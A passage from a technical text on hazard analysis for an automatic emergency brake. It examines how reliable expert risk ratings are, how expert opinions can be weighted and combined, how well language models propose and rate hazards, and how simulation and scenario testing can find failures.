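The argument therefore supports only a weaker conclusion, that expert judgement plausibly deserves special standing for well-understood local causes but not for accident frequencies in general. Much of Rae and Alexander's evidence comes from outside engineering, and part of it shows only a lack of data on experts' accuracy. For example, they cite a review of eight studies comparing experts with lay people, none of which measured accuracy. Three experiments with engineers and safety specialists provide more direct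 evidence on reliability.

### Safety specialists rate a driverless pod

In *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017) asked 12 people with experience in car safety assessment to rate two hazardous events. Eight were functional safety specialists who had taken part in committee discussions on ISO 26262. Both events involved a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h and no steering wheel or pedals. In one event the pod drives into a pedestrian or cyclist, and in the other it brakes without cause.

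The participants worked in three groups of four, over four 25-minute rounds. Each group had to agree on severity, exposure and controllability, which together determine the ASIL. Some members changed groups after the first and third rounds. Before the third round, the researchers handed out written rules that assigned a severity to each combination of obstacle and speeds, and a controllability to each combination of speed, distance, braking and time to collision.

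| Round | Written rules | Pod hits a pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes without cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B and C | QM, A and B |
| 2 | No | QM, C and C | QM, A and A |
| 3 | Yes | Three different grades | Three different grades |
| 4 | Yes | Groups still differ | A, A and A |

In the second round, two groups gave the collision with a pedestrian the second-strictest grade, while the third thought normal engineering practice was enough.

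Khastgir and colleagues conclude that the rules reduced variation, but the results support this only weakly. In the round when the groups first used the rules, they disagreed as much as they had at the start, and their controllability ratings became more varied. By the fourth round they had already discussed the same two events three times, and no comparison group continued without the rules, so repeated discussion could explain the one case of full agreement.

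That agreement was also partly accidental. In the fourth round, one group rated the severity of needless braking a step higher than the other two groups. Since the ASIL depends on the sum of the three ratings, this group must have given a lower rating for exposure or controllability to reach the same ASIL. A company that compared only the final ASILs would not notice that its experts disagreed about the underlying ratings.

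The researchers had written no rules for exposure because they expected everyone to choose the highest value, but for the collision, exposure ratings varied more than those for severity or controllability. The groups attributed their differences to training, experience and culture, and each had made its own assumptions about details missing from the rules, such as the type of collision. Experts could reduce this source of disagreement by writing down their assumptions next to each rating.

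Better rules might make the ratings more reliable without making them more accurate. In several rows, the controllability table rates a pod travelling below 11 km/h as harder to control than one travelling at 11 to 16 km/h with the same braking, distance category and time to collision. If every group had followed these rows exactly, they would all have agreed on a questionable rating. Khastgir and colleagues told participants not to challenge the rules, and left validity for later work. They also mention that carmakers prefer lower grades because these cost less, and such a shared preference can produce agreement too.

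### Machine ratings compared with reference answers

A larger experiment, reported in *From risks to requirements* (Malm, Venho-Ahonen and colleagues, 2015), included reference answers. People from industry and research read short descriptions of hazards and rated each by two methods. Nine cases concerned mobile machines such as loaders, and the other nine a robot cell. Participants gave 299 pairs of ratings across the two sets.

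One method, from the machinery standard ISO 13849-1, uses two levels each for severity, frequency and avoidability, and gives a required performance level from a (least strict) to e. The other, from IEC 62061, uses four factors with up to five levels each, and gives either a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 3 or no requirement.

For the mobile machines, the reference answers came from examples in published standards. With the ISO 13849-1 method, about a quarter of the ratings (44 of 169) matched the reference, and another 70 were one level away. For one case, the ratings covered the whole range: seven people or groups chose level a, four b, two c, two d and two e, and one saw no need for any requirement.

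The case most like the brake's false alarms was a tractor loader that brakes unexpectedly at up to 40 km/h. The reference answer was that this needs no special requirement. Only one of the 19 respondents gave this answer using the ISO 13849-1 method, and 17 chose level c or d, so they agreed fairly well with one another but not with the standard. But the standards' examples are not binding, and the description mentioned that the machine could run over a bystander, so the respondents may have had good reasons to disagree. Since nobody knows the true risk, the comparison only measures agreement with a committee.

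The choice of method also affected the result. For the mobile machines, the same respondents reached equivalent levels by both methods in only 51% of cases. The IEC method gave the stricter result in 34% and the ISO method in 15%. This is partly because the IEC table never leads to SIL 1 when severity is at its highest level, so a respondent who thinks a death is possible reaches SIL 2 or higher.

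The wording of the cases also mattered. Across nine mobile-machine cases, the readability of the description, measured by a standard formula, had a correlation of 0.90 with how many ratings matched the reference. In the robot cell, the experts who set the reference answers gave an unintended start-up the lowest level because instructions required technicians to padlock the door open before entering. None of the 17 ISO ratings was that low, and Malm and colleagues think the raters missed the padlock instruction.

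Respondents typically spent about 40 minutes in total on the nine mobile-machine cases and usually had no standards or data to consult, so a real assessment should do better. But more domain knowledge did not shift ratings in a consistent direction. Specialists in mobile machines gave lower ratings than average and robot specialists gave slightly higher ones, though both groups were small.

### Experts and ordinary drivers in a simulator

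Controllability ratings depend on how ordinary drivers react, so experts can be compared with the people they are judging. *Influence of Expertise on the Judgment of Controllability*, by Galaske, Farid and Bengler, compares 19 BMW employees who had worked on controllability assessments with 33 people who had little or no experience of driver assistance. Everyone drove four scenarios twice in a driving simulator and rated how disturbing each one was. In two scenarios, a steering assistant pulled the car to the right. In the other two, an automated system asked the driver to take over because of an obstacle ahead.

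If expertise brings people closer to a correct answer, the experts' ratings should vary less than the other drivers' ratings. The spread differed significantly between the two groups in only one of the eight drives. If the tests were independent, eight tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one such result by chance about a third of the time. Repeating a scenario also changed the experts' ratings about as much as the other drivers' ratings.

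The experts' ratings tended to be more critical. The estimated difference was in this direction in all eight drives and was statistically significant in three. Galaske and colleagues suggest that expert reviews could therefore help identify severely uncontrollable designs early. But more critical ratings are useful only if they distinguish dangerous designs from safe ones, which the experiment did not test.

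*Confidence and Reliability in Driving Simulator Based Expert Reviews of ADAS Controllability* (2015) describes a similar experiment on advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS). Fifteen controllability experts and 49 ordinary drivers rated how critical seven scenarios of partly automated driving were and how confident they were in each rating. Measuring calibration requires both confidence ratings and the true criticality of each scenario, which is not known. Researchers can therefore check whether confident people repeat their ratings, but not whether those ratings are right.

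Direct tests on drivers avoid this problem. Galaske and colleagues describe the car industry's code of practice for controllability, under which 20 ordinary drivers face the situation and the system passes if all of them control it. If only 85% of all drivers could control the situation, all 20 would succeed about 4% of the time (0.85²⁰), so a pass is fairly strong evidence that more than 85% can. ISO 26262 requires 90% for a C2 rating and 99% for C1. Demonstrating 99% this way would take about 300 drivers, which explains why companies still ask experts.

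Even the smaller test would be worthwhile for the brake. If many drivers in a simulator hit the brake pedal or do nothing, the rating for needless braking rises from C2 to C3 and the event becomes ASIL D, regardless of what the experts expected.

### Asking better questions and combining the answers

Rae and Alexander describe several ways in which the wording of a question can bias an expert's answer. Experts who receive detailed information about driver error and little about mechanical failure tend to blame the driver, although missing information should only make them less certain. They also tend to stay close to the first number they hear or think of. Phrases such as "medium likelihood" mean different things to different people, so two experts can choose the same phrase and disagree about the risk.

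An interviewer can improve expert judgements in simple ways, such as letting experts look for the information they want and asking for the highest and lowest plausible values before a best estimate. Practice questions with feedback reduce overconfidence. The evidence on dividing a problem into smaller estimates is mixed. Dividing it lets specialists answer the parts they know and may allow errors to cancel out, but the problem can be divided wrongly.

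Asking several experts and averaging their answers usually helps. If 60 in 1,000 drivers would fail and two experts estimate 20 and 120, their errors are 40 and 60, but the average of 70 is wrong by only 10. If both estimates are too low, say 20 and 40, their average is wrong by 30, the same as the average of their individual errors. Averaging is never worse, on average, than picking one of the experts at random, and it is better whenever the estimates lie on both sides of the truth.

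Discussion is less predictable, because experts can correct one another's mistakes but may also adopt the opinion of the group's most confident member. Rae and Alexander recommend letting people share their information, making sure minority views are heard, and giving everyone a chance to revise their estimate afterwards.

Elaborate mathematical methods for combining expert opinions, such as fuzzy logic and Bayesian networks, have drawn strong criticism. A review of maritime accident research found more than 30 papers that fed expert opinions into Bayesian networks, but none provided evidence that this improved accuracy. Complicated methods can also make a weak estimate look more trustworthy than it is.

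### Weighting experts by their record

Roger Cooke's Classical Model gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. For each quantity, an analyst asks every expert for three values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below. Some of the questions, called calibration questions, have answers that the analyst knows or will soon learn but the experts do not know.

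Suppose a driving instructor and a brake engineer each answer ten calibration questions about earlier simulator tests. If they were perfectly calibrated, the true answers would on average be distributed as in the first row:

| | Below the 5% value | Between 5% and 50% | Between 50% and 95% | Above the 95% value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Instructor | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
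| Engineer | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Six of the ten answers fall outside the engineer's ranges, when only one should. To score this, the analyst calculates

2n × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where n is the number of questions, sᵢ is the observed share of answers in each column and pᵢ is the expected share. An empty column counts as zero. The result is 1.5 for the instructor and 15.0 for the engineer. A statistical table (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom) converts these into the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly, about 0.68 for the instructor and 0.002 for the engineer. This chance is the expert's statistical accuracy.

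The analyst then multiplies it by a score for informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges. Even if the engineer's ranges are twice as informative, the instructor gets more than 99% of the weight. Many analysts would exclude the engineer altogether.

The weights given to the experts can change the integrity level. The instructor's middle estimate is that 120 of 1,000 drivers would fail to cancel a needless stop, while the engineer's is 8. With the brake's other ratings (S3 and E4), the instructor's estimate leads to C3 and ASIL D, and the engineer's to C1 and ASIL B. The simple average of 64 leads to C2 and ASIL C. Cooke's method gives almost the same estimate as the instructor.

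Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, examined 49 studies that used the method, on subjects from volcanoes to errors by air traffic controllers. Only 133 of the 516 experts had a statistical accuracy above the conventional 5% threshold. The others, about three-quarters, gave ranges that were inconsistent with the correct answers to their test questions.

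To test the weights given to experts' answers, researchers calculated them from about 80% of the calibration questions and applied them to the rest. The weighted combination had a better overall score than equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies. Another test examined whether good experts are merely lucky. The researchers shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times to remove any consistent differences between experts. The real panel's average statistical accuracy exceeded that of 95% of the shuffled panels in 20 studies, compared with the two or three expected if there were no such differences.

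These are strong results, although they come from the method's inventor and his colleagues. Performance weighting had the better overall score in the test on the remaining questions because its ranges were narrower, but its average statistical accuracy was lower than that of equal weighting (0.43 against 0.54). A safety engineer who uses the upper end of a range to set a requirement may prefer the wider ranges that equal weighting gives.

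The weights given to experts can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, seven of the experts each went from having no weight to having all of it, depending on which 13 questions the analysts used.

### The dispute over the test questions

According to Rae and Alexander's summary of the dispute, Bolger and Rowe object that the calibration questions measure the wrong skill, because success depends largely on being good at expressing uncertainty. Someone who knows little about brakes but gives suitably wide ranges could outscore a knowledgeable engineer who is overconfident. Bolger and Rowe see no reason to expect the higher scorer to do better on the actual risk question.

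Cooke replies that the weights are meant to reward calibration. He sees no reason to think that people who are well calibrated on the test questions will be badly calibrated on the real one.

The 49 studies partly support Cooke, since weights based on some questions improved the overall score on others. But all these questions had known answers, so the result is most relevant when the unknown quantity resembles them, as when experts predict a new simulator test from their knowledge of old ones. The method works best in such cases, where direct measurement is almost possible. For a collision that happens once in 10 million hours, an analyst would struggle to find ten similar events with known frequencies. The method therefore has the least support for rare events, which are the ones engineers most need help with.

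Cooke and colleagues provide the kind of evidence that Rae and Alexander could not find for Bayesian networks and fuzzy logic. A maker that has good calibration questions and a trained analyst has reason to use the method. Otherwise, weighting the experts' full probability distributions equally is reasonable. Averaging the ends of their ranges is unreasonable because it can give a range that all the experts consider very unlikely. For example, if one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6.

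### Separate teams

A maker can also use disagreement between experts to find mistakes. Khastgir and colleagues mention a proposal for a second team to repeat the hazard analysis independently and check the first team's assumptions. Two teams could also write the safety requirements separately and then compare them. If only one team requires the brake to work for people pushing bicycles, the comparison will reveal the gap before anyone collects training data.

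The benefit of using two teams depends on whether they miss different requirements. Suppose a complete list would contain 100 requirements and each team misses 30. If the omissions are independent, both teams miss about 9, and 42 appear on only one list. Now suppose 20 of the requirements concern situations that neither team has experienced, and each team independently misses another 10 of the remaining 80. Both teams then miss about 21, and about 18 appear on only one list. The two lists agree more closely in the second case, but the combined list omits about 12 more requirements.

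The maker should therefore choose teams with different backgrounds, and should not take close agreement between them as proof that the list is complete. One team might include a driving instructor and a paramedic, and the other a road-accident investigator and a wheelchair user. The teams should also work from separate sources where possible, because if they share a description of the brake, both can copy an error in it. When their lists differ, they should find out why before merging them.

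Khastgir and colleagues consider two teams impractical for carmakers because of the time and staff required. But respondents to the survey by Malm and colleagues, mostly from the Nordic machinery sector, estimated that risk assessment takes about 5% of design resources on average, while raising an existing control system from SIL 1 to SIL 2 adds about 80% to the cost or resources. A second assessment that prevents one unnecessary upgrade could easily pay for itself, and one that reveals a missing requirement could save lives. These are rough estimates from another industry, but they suggest that a carmaker could afford a second team at least for its most serious hazards.

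### Questions for experts and questions for data

The maker of the brake should ask experts about causes, missing situations and the meaning of observations, and should measure frequencies wherever it can:

| Question | Best source |
|---|---|
| Why might a driver touch the pedal without meaning to brake? | Driving instructors |
| Which pedestrians are missing from the test scenarios? | Instructors, accident investigators and wheelchair users |
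| How far does the car travel before it stops? | Brake engineers, confirmed on a test track |
| How many drivers cancel a needless stop in time? | Simulator tests with ordinary drivers |
| How often does a vehicle follow closely in city traffic? | Recordings from cars on the road |
| How often does the component miss a child between parked cars? | Tests on whole encounters |

Experts are still needed for the last three questions, because they can tell the maker which drivers, roads and encounters to include. But an instructor's confident answer cannot replace the measurement. The component's miss rate is especially hard to judge from experience, because an instructor knows which pedestrians people overlook, and a neural network may overlook different ones.

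When a decision cannot wait for data, the maker has to use an expert estimate, and can allow for its uncertainty by designing for the unfavourable end of the range. In the earlier calculation for a self-driving car, the permitted miss rate depended on how often the other safeguards fail. If experts estimate that they fail between 1 time in 20 and 1 time in 5, the permitted rate lies between 1 sustained miss in 50,000 encounters and 1 in 200,000. The maker should design for 1 in 200,000 and relax the requirement only if measurements show that the safeguards fail less often than 1 time in 5.

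## Language models as assistants in hazard analysis

Carmakers may find a second team of experts too expensive, but their engineers can now get a second list of hazards from a large language model for almost nothing. A large language model is a neural network, trained on vast amounts of text, that writes an answer to a request (the prompt). ChatGPT is the best-known example. Engineers use the model as a tool for the analysis, and it is not part of the machine under analysis.

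Whether a language model can stand in for scarce experts depends on the task. A model that makes many errors can still be useful for proposing hazards, because someone can reject a nonexistent hazard in a few minutes. The same model can be unfit for rating hazards, because developers may leave out safeguards if it rates a real hazard too low.

### Proposing hazards

In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) asked ChatGPT 78 questions about a water heater, based on the types of unsafe command defined in STPA. One question was whether opening the inflow valve too early could overheat the water. ChatGPT correctly answered no, but wrongly added that the valve does not affect the water temperature, when incoming water can cool the tank. Of all the answers, 64% contained something correct and useful. The share of incorrect words rose from 11% to 36% as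 Diemert and Weber made the heater more complex, and even their most complex heater was far simpler than a car.

Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, used ChatGPT for an STPA of an automatic emergency brake and compared the results with a published analysis by experts. After a single request, ChatGPT missed some of the unsafe commands that the experts had identified. When analysts led it through the method step by step, it listed all of them and more. It listed the most when the analysts also examined each answer before writing the next prompt, but this took the most time and skill. The published analysis listed only four ways in which the braking command could be unsafe, so exceeding it was not hard. The study also did not include experts who spent the same time on the task without the model.

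For a second system, which manages electricity demand, Qi and colleagues compared a general-purpose prompt with one that spelled out the parts of an unsafe command. With the second prompt, the share of correct answers was 6 percentage points higher, but the model correctly identified 1.5 fewer unsafe commands per query. The general-purpose prompt is probably better for an engineer who wants ideas and can accept more errors.

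Models working alone have struggled to look at the whole system, which is the central idea of STPA. *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), a workshop talk, reports that ChatGPT, after being given the STPA handbook, listed "thermal control system malfunction" as a hazard of a satellite. This is a component failure, which belongs in an FMEA. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, also found no systems thinking in unaided analyses by ChatGPT and Gemini, and the models did not build on their earlier answers.

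*Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on filling in HAZOP worksheets from the same piping diagram. The worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to one prepared by experts, yet only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. A text can closely resemble a correct one and still be wrong. For example, "a blocked valve raises the pressure upstream" becomes false if "upstream" is changed to "downstream". Most of the proposed safeguards were procedures for people to follow.

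Low validity increases the time experts spend to find each new hazard. Suppose a model's list contains 50 real hazards of the brake and 37% of its entries are valid. The engineers then have to check about 135 entries, which takes 11 hours at five minutes each. If 15 of the 50 hazards are new to them, they spend 45 minutes for each new hazard. At 19% validity, they spend almost an hour and a half. Either is a small amount of time for finding a hazard that could kill someone, provided that the engineers do not take the hours from their own search.

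### Rating hazards

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, report the largest test of language models' hazard ratings. They collected 3,000 cases from industrial hazard analyses under ISO 26262, all involving a car that produces unintended drive force. Certified safety engineers had rated each case's severity, exposure and controllability, which together determine its integrity level. Nine language models then rated 1,000 of the cases, with three solved examples in each prompt.

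The best model, GPT-5.5, assigned the correct level in 41.5% of cases and reached a macro-F1 of 0.261. The F1 score for one level combines two shares: precision, the share of cases given that level that deserve it, and recall, the share of cases deserving that level that receive it. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all levels, so a rare level counts as much as a common one. Suppose that of 100 hazardous events, 70 are rated QM (normal engineering practice is enough), 15 ASIL A, 10 ASIL B and 5 ASIL C. A program that always answers QM is right in 70% of cases. Its precision for QM is 0.7 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.82. Its F1 for each of the other three levels is 0, so its macro-F1 is 0.21.

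Wu and colleagues also wrote a simple program that derives the ratings from facts such as the speed difference between two vehicles. It scored 0.171 and beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

Half of these combinations included an instruction to write out the reasoning before answering, a common way to improve answers. Across all nine models, this instruction raised the share of ASIL A to C cases wrongly rated QM, the most dangerous error, from 14.9% to 41.0%. For ASIL C, the highest level in the collection, the share rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. Overall accuracy can improve despite this change. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave more correct answers with written reasoning (45% instead of 39%), but its macro-F1 fell from 0.259 to 0.202. QM is common in the collection, so a shift towards QM can gain more correct answers than it loses. An engineer who reviewed only the events that a model had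 rated A or higher would miss those it had wrongly rated QM.

Models also err in the other direction, often on controllability. In one case, a car is slowing from 40 km/h and a pedestrian or cyclist is crossing 33 metres ahead. The engineers rated this C1 and therefore ASIL B, but a model rated it C3, which led to ASIL D. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² stops in about 24 metres. The unintended drive force would lengthen this somewhat, but the calculation supports the engineers' rating.

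The benchmark covers one type of malfunction and uses the engineers' labels as the correct answers. Two trained reviewers agreed on about 90% of the annotations before a senior engineer settled the rest. Khastgir and colleagues found far less agreement among groups rating a driverless pod, but the SAFARI reviewers were checking existing ratings, and people may accept a rating they would not have chosen themselves. Stronger models released since the test may score higher, but their scores would still only measure agreement with engineers.

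SAFARI also tested proposals, with less clear results. The models identified almost all the people at risk, but their descriptions of how the accident would happen scored only about 0.2 out of 1. Another language model assigned these scores, which correlated strongly with those of certified engineers. In one example, the model's description left out the downhill road that was in the engineers' version. The scenario Wu and colleagues print for this case does not mention a slope, so the low scores may partly reflect details that the models were not given.

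### What a draft does to its reader

The obvious remedy for a model's errors is to have an expert review its draft. Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024), in *Welcome Your New AI Teammate*, automated as much of the car industry's hazard analysis as they could and still considered expert review crucial. Siddique accepts that reviewers can correct what is in a draft, but argues that reading it first makes them worse at noticing what is missing. Siddique calls this effect the competence shadow and attributes it to four mechanisms:

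- Scope framing: the draft suggests what kind of thing counts as a hazard, so other kinds become harder to think of.
- Attention: checking a list is a limited task with visible progress, while searching for missing hazards is open-ended, so most of the effort goes into checking.
- Confidence: an engineer who thinks of a hazard that is absent from the draft may doubt it and drop it.
- Time: managers see a draft appear in minutes and shorten the schedule for the whole analysis.

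Suppose a draft for the brake lists a frozen image, a dirty lens, low hydraulic pressure and missed pedestrians. The reviewer confirms each one and adds a broken cable. But a reviewer working from a list of failures has no reason to think of the brake releasing early when the car's nose tips down, because nothing has broken.

The order of work could affect how many hazards an engineer and a language model find between them. Suppose the brake has 100 hazards, and an engineer working alone finds 70 while a model finds 50. If they work separately and their omissions are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% of the hazards, so the combined list contains 85.

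Shared blind spots reduce this number, as they do for two teams of experts. Suppose 20 of the hazards appear in no published text and lie outside the engineer's experience, so neither the engineer nor the model can find them. Of the other 80, the engineer misses 10 and the model misses 30, and both miss about 4 of the same hazards. The combined list then contains 76 hazards instead of 85.

Suppose instead that the engineer reads the model's draft first and has less time for the review. The draft supplies 50 hazards, and the engineer has to find the other 50. If the engineer and the model have no shared blind spots, an engineer with the full schedule who hadn't seen the draft would find 70% of those, for the same total of 85. If the draft and the shorter schedule reduce that share to 40%, the total is 70, the same as the engineer would find alone. At 20%, the total is 60, which is 10 fewer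 than the engineer would find without the model.

### Four ways to divide the work

Siddique compares four arrangements, assuming that an engineer alone finds 85% of the hazards and a model 65%:

| Arrangement | Estimated share of hazards found |
|---|---|
| The model writes a draft and an engineer reviews it | 68% |
| Three engineers and the model work separately, and a lead analyst merges the lists | 88% |
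| An engineer does the analysis, and the model only formats it and cross-checks it against standards | 84% |
| An engineer does the analysis first, and the model then looks for gaps | 90% |

These percentages come from formulas with assumed inputs, and nobody has measured those inputs in safety engineering, as Siddique acknowledges. For the first arrangement, Siddique assumes that framing leaves 80% of the possible hazards in view, that 30% of the effort goes into searching for new ones, that 70% of the engineer's own findings survive self-doubt, and that 60% of the time remains. Multiplied together, these leave about a tenth of the engineer's normal ability. The engineer then finds 8.6% of the hazards missing from the draft instead of 85%, and the total is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 = 68%. By the same formula, a draft would have to contain about 84% of all hazards before reviewing it matched the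 engineer working alone. (The first version of the paper prints 74%, which does not follow from its formula.)

The estimate for reviewed drafts is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that 30% of the effort finds 30% of the hazards. People tend to find the obvious hazards early, so an engineer who finds 85% of the hazards in ten hours would probably find well over a quarter of them in three hours.

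The table also compares one reviewer with three separate engineers. The first arrangement rises to 73% with three reviewers, and the second falls to 84% with one engineer, which is less than the engineer finds alone. This is impossible because adding a second list never removes hazards from the first. The error arises because the formula subtracts shared blind spots in addition to the hazards that the engineer was already assumed to miss.

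If reading the draft narrows what people look for at all, the same people with the same time will find more by making their own list first, so the argument for working separately does not depend on these numbers. The numbers do matter for deciding whether a reviewed draft is better or worse than no model.

### Automation bias and the case for assistance

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of searching and judging for oneself. Siddique cites decades of research on it, including a review that attributes it to the way attention works rather than to mere carelessness. Siddique also cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which those who used a language model did 19 percentage points worse on tasks beyond the model's abilities, though it helped them with other tasks. This research makes the four mechanisms plausible. But the consultants were not looking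 for hazards, and Siddique cites no experiment that measured the effect on safety engineers.

The main arguments for using language models in hazard analysis are breadth, speed and consistency, of which breadth has the best support. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses language models to help work through dozens of stakeholders, hundreds of losses and thousands of hazards, more than a workshop could list in a day, but warns against relying on them to automate the whole analysis. In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, Collier, Gruss and Abrahams asked product safety professionals to judge ChatGPT's work on six consumer products, such as window blinds and bath toys. ChatGPT did better at brainstorming failures than at giving guidance, which the professionals found too generic.

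Generic entries can still be useful. Gültekin, Lilja and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment*, had 12 safety and security experts use a language model to assess the risks of attacks on forestry machines. Some experts pointed out that specialists concentrate on unusual risks and may miss obvious ones. None of the 12 trusted the model's complete draft, and its risk scores seemed arbitrary to them. But nine saw value in having it criticise an assessment that people had already written, which is close to Siddique's fourth arrangement. These opinions come from sessions in which each expert used Llama 2, a small and now old model, for 10 to 15 minutes.

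Language models speed up only the writing in a hazard analysis. In the HAZOP study, the cheapest model produced a worksheet for about one US cent, but the engineers would still have had to find the valid scenarios in it.

The claim that language models are consistent has less support. A model can go through the 700 deviations of a large HAZOP without getting tired, unlike a team of people. But it may answer the same prompt differently each time. Gültekin and colleagues ran every prompt five times and picked the most representative answer.

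### An experiment that would decide

Both sides could be right, since a model may add hazards to the list while making the engineers who read its output less observant. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to randomly assign safety engineers to three groups and give each group the same number of hours. One group would work without a model, another would start from a model's draft, and the third would make its own list before seeing the model's. All would analyse the same machine, ideally one whose accidents became known only after the model's training data ended. Judges who did not know which group wrote each list would count its valid hazards, giving more weight to severe ones.

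The most informative figure would be the percentage of the hazards omitted from the draft that its readers still find. In the example with 100 hazards, the draft does more harm than good if this figure is below 40%. If engineers' scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, about 35 people per group would be enough to detect a difference of 10 points four times out of five. A fourth group, given a draft and less time, would test the effect of a shortened schedule, which may matter more in companies than any effect of the draft on engineers' thinking.

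Until someone runs such an experiment, the maker of the brake has good reason to let its experts finish their own list before they see the model's. If seeing the model's draft first would have done no harm, the maker loses only the time it might have saved. In the example, the experts list 70 hazards and the model offers 15 new ones, so the final list contains 80 even if the experts wrongly reject a third of the model's suggestions. The model only adds to the experts' work, and the ratings still come from people and measurements.

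The tool also needs its own hazard analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to software that uses a language model for safety analysis. The hazards it identifies include an unlogged request to the model and a report emailed before its errors are resolved. For the brake, the log should also show whether an engineer or the model listed each hazard first because, as Siddique points out, a finished table produced by careful reasoning can look identical to one that a reviewer merely accepted.

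## Testing for failures and for failure rates

Once the hazards are listed, the brake's engineers can test for them. They may want to find situations in which the brake fails, so they can fix it, or to estimate how often it will fail on the road. A test designed for one purpose is usually poorly suited to the other.

Suppose the engineers stage 1,000 demands on the brake and concentrate on the kinds that worry them:

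| Scenario | Tests | Misses | Miss rate | Share of demands on the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child between parked cars | 500 | 100 | 20% | 2% |
| Dark clothes on a dark street | 300 | 180 | 60% | 1% |
| Everything else | 200 | 0 | 0% | 97% |

The brake missed 280 of 1,000 pedestrians, or 28%. This figure depends on which tests the engineers chose. Weighted by how often each scenario occurs on the road, the miss rate is 0.02 × 20% + 0.01 × 60% + 0.97 × 0% = 1%.

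The test worked well as a search for failures, giving the engineers 280 examples to learn from, but it provides only a weak estimate of the miss rate. A run of 200 ordinary demands without a miss is compatible with a miss rate of up to 1.5% in that scenario, which would raise the overall miss rate to about 2.5%. A good estimate needs most of its tests in the ordinary scenario, where engineers looking for faults expect to find the fewest.

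### Scenario catalogues

The National Academies describe an approach in which engineers divide the whole operational design domain into a catalogue of scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing or merging onto an expressway, and then measure the error rate in each one. A scenario can specify the weather and whether parked cars, pedestrians or cyclists are present. The catalogue should also cover deliberate attacks on the component. The catalogue is easier to complete for a warehouse robot than for a car, because a warehouse is more predictable.

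Combining 5 kinds of light, 4 of weather, 6 of pedestrian, 5 of clothing, 8 of movement and 6 speeds gives 28,800 scenarios for testing the brake. Engineers can instead choose tests so that every pair of values occurs together at least once. This takes at least 48 tests (8 movements × 6 speeds), and a good plan needs few more. But a component that fails only when a child, darkness and rain coincide could pass all of them. Covering every combination of three values takes at least 288 tests.

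Domain experts help decide which combinations to test beyond this minimum. They also have to say what the brake should do in each scenario. If a pedestrian is standing at the kerb looking at a phone, the right response could be to brake, slow down or carry on, and testers can't tell whether the system passed until someone has decided which.

### Searching in simulation

A simulator can run far more scenarios than a test track. It draws the street, sends the image to the learned component, passes the score to the braking code and moves the car accordingly. Running scenarios at random is inefficient when failures are rare, so engineers often use a search program to minimise a safety margin, such as the distance left between the car and the pedestrian when the car stops. The program changes one feature of the scenario, keeps the change if the margin shrinks, and repeats until the margin falls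 below zero, which means a collision.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead and the car brakes at 8 m/s². If v is the speed in m/s and t is the time the brake needs to detect her and respond, the margin is 20 − vt − v²/16 metres. A short search might run as follows:

| Change | Speed | Response time | Margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scenario | 40 km/h | 0.5 s | 6.7 m | |
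| Darker street | 40 km/h | 0.8 s | 3.4 m | Keep |
| Lighter coat | 40 km/h | 0.6 s | 5.6 m | Undo |
| Faster car | 50 km/h | 0.8 s | −3.2 m | Keep: collision |

If the simulator reported only whether the car hit her, the first three runs would look the same and the program would have no direction to follow.

The search can get stuck at a scenario where every small change increases the margin, even though a larger change would lead to a collision, so engineers start it from many different scenarios. It may also return many slight variations of one failure. The number of collisions it finds therefore depends on the search program and cannot be used as a failure rate.

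Some of the collisions are unavoidable. If the pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car needs almost 15 metres to stop, even if its brakes respond in 0.2 seconds. Engineers can remove such cases by repeating each collision with a perfect detector in place of the learned component and excluding those that still occur. They also need a second measure for needless braking, because a car that stopped for everyone on the pavement would have large margins.

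The simulator can be wrong. Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash, for example, assumed perfect sensors and so could not reveal errors in perception. A perception component may fail to recognise a pedestrian in an artificial image but recognise a real one, or it may pass only because the image lacks the glare and dirt that would have made it fail. Engineers can check the simulator by restaging some of the encounters on a track with a dummy.

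Engineers should restage encounters that the brake passed in simulation as well as those it failed. Suppose the brake fails 200 of 10,000 randomly drawn simulated encounters. The engineers restage 20 of the failures and 20 of the passes, and the real brake fails in 12 of the simulated failures and 1 of the simulated passes. These rates suggest about 120 real failures among the 200 encounters and 490 among the other 9,800. The second estimate is shaky because it rests on one event, but restaging only the simulated failures would have given the engineers no sign that most real failures might occur in encounters the brake passed in simulation.

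### Changing the input to expose shortcuts

A component that recognises bears by the snow behind them can pass any test in which all the bears stand on snow. To detect such shortcuts, the National Academies recommend tests that change the background of an image or randomly alter inputs that should not matter. For the brake, engineers could erase the stripes from a photograph of a pedestrian on a marked crossing. If the score drops from 0.9 to 0.3, the component was relying on the stripes.

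These tests need no new labels because the pedestrian is still in the image, so engineers can produce thousands of tests from existing photographs. But the editing may leave traces that lower the score by themselves, so engineers should also make edits that keep the stripes and compare the two results.

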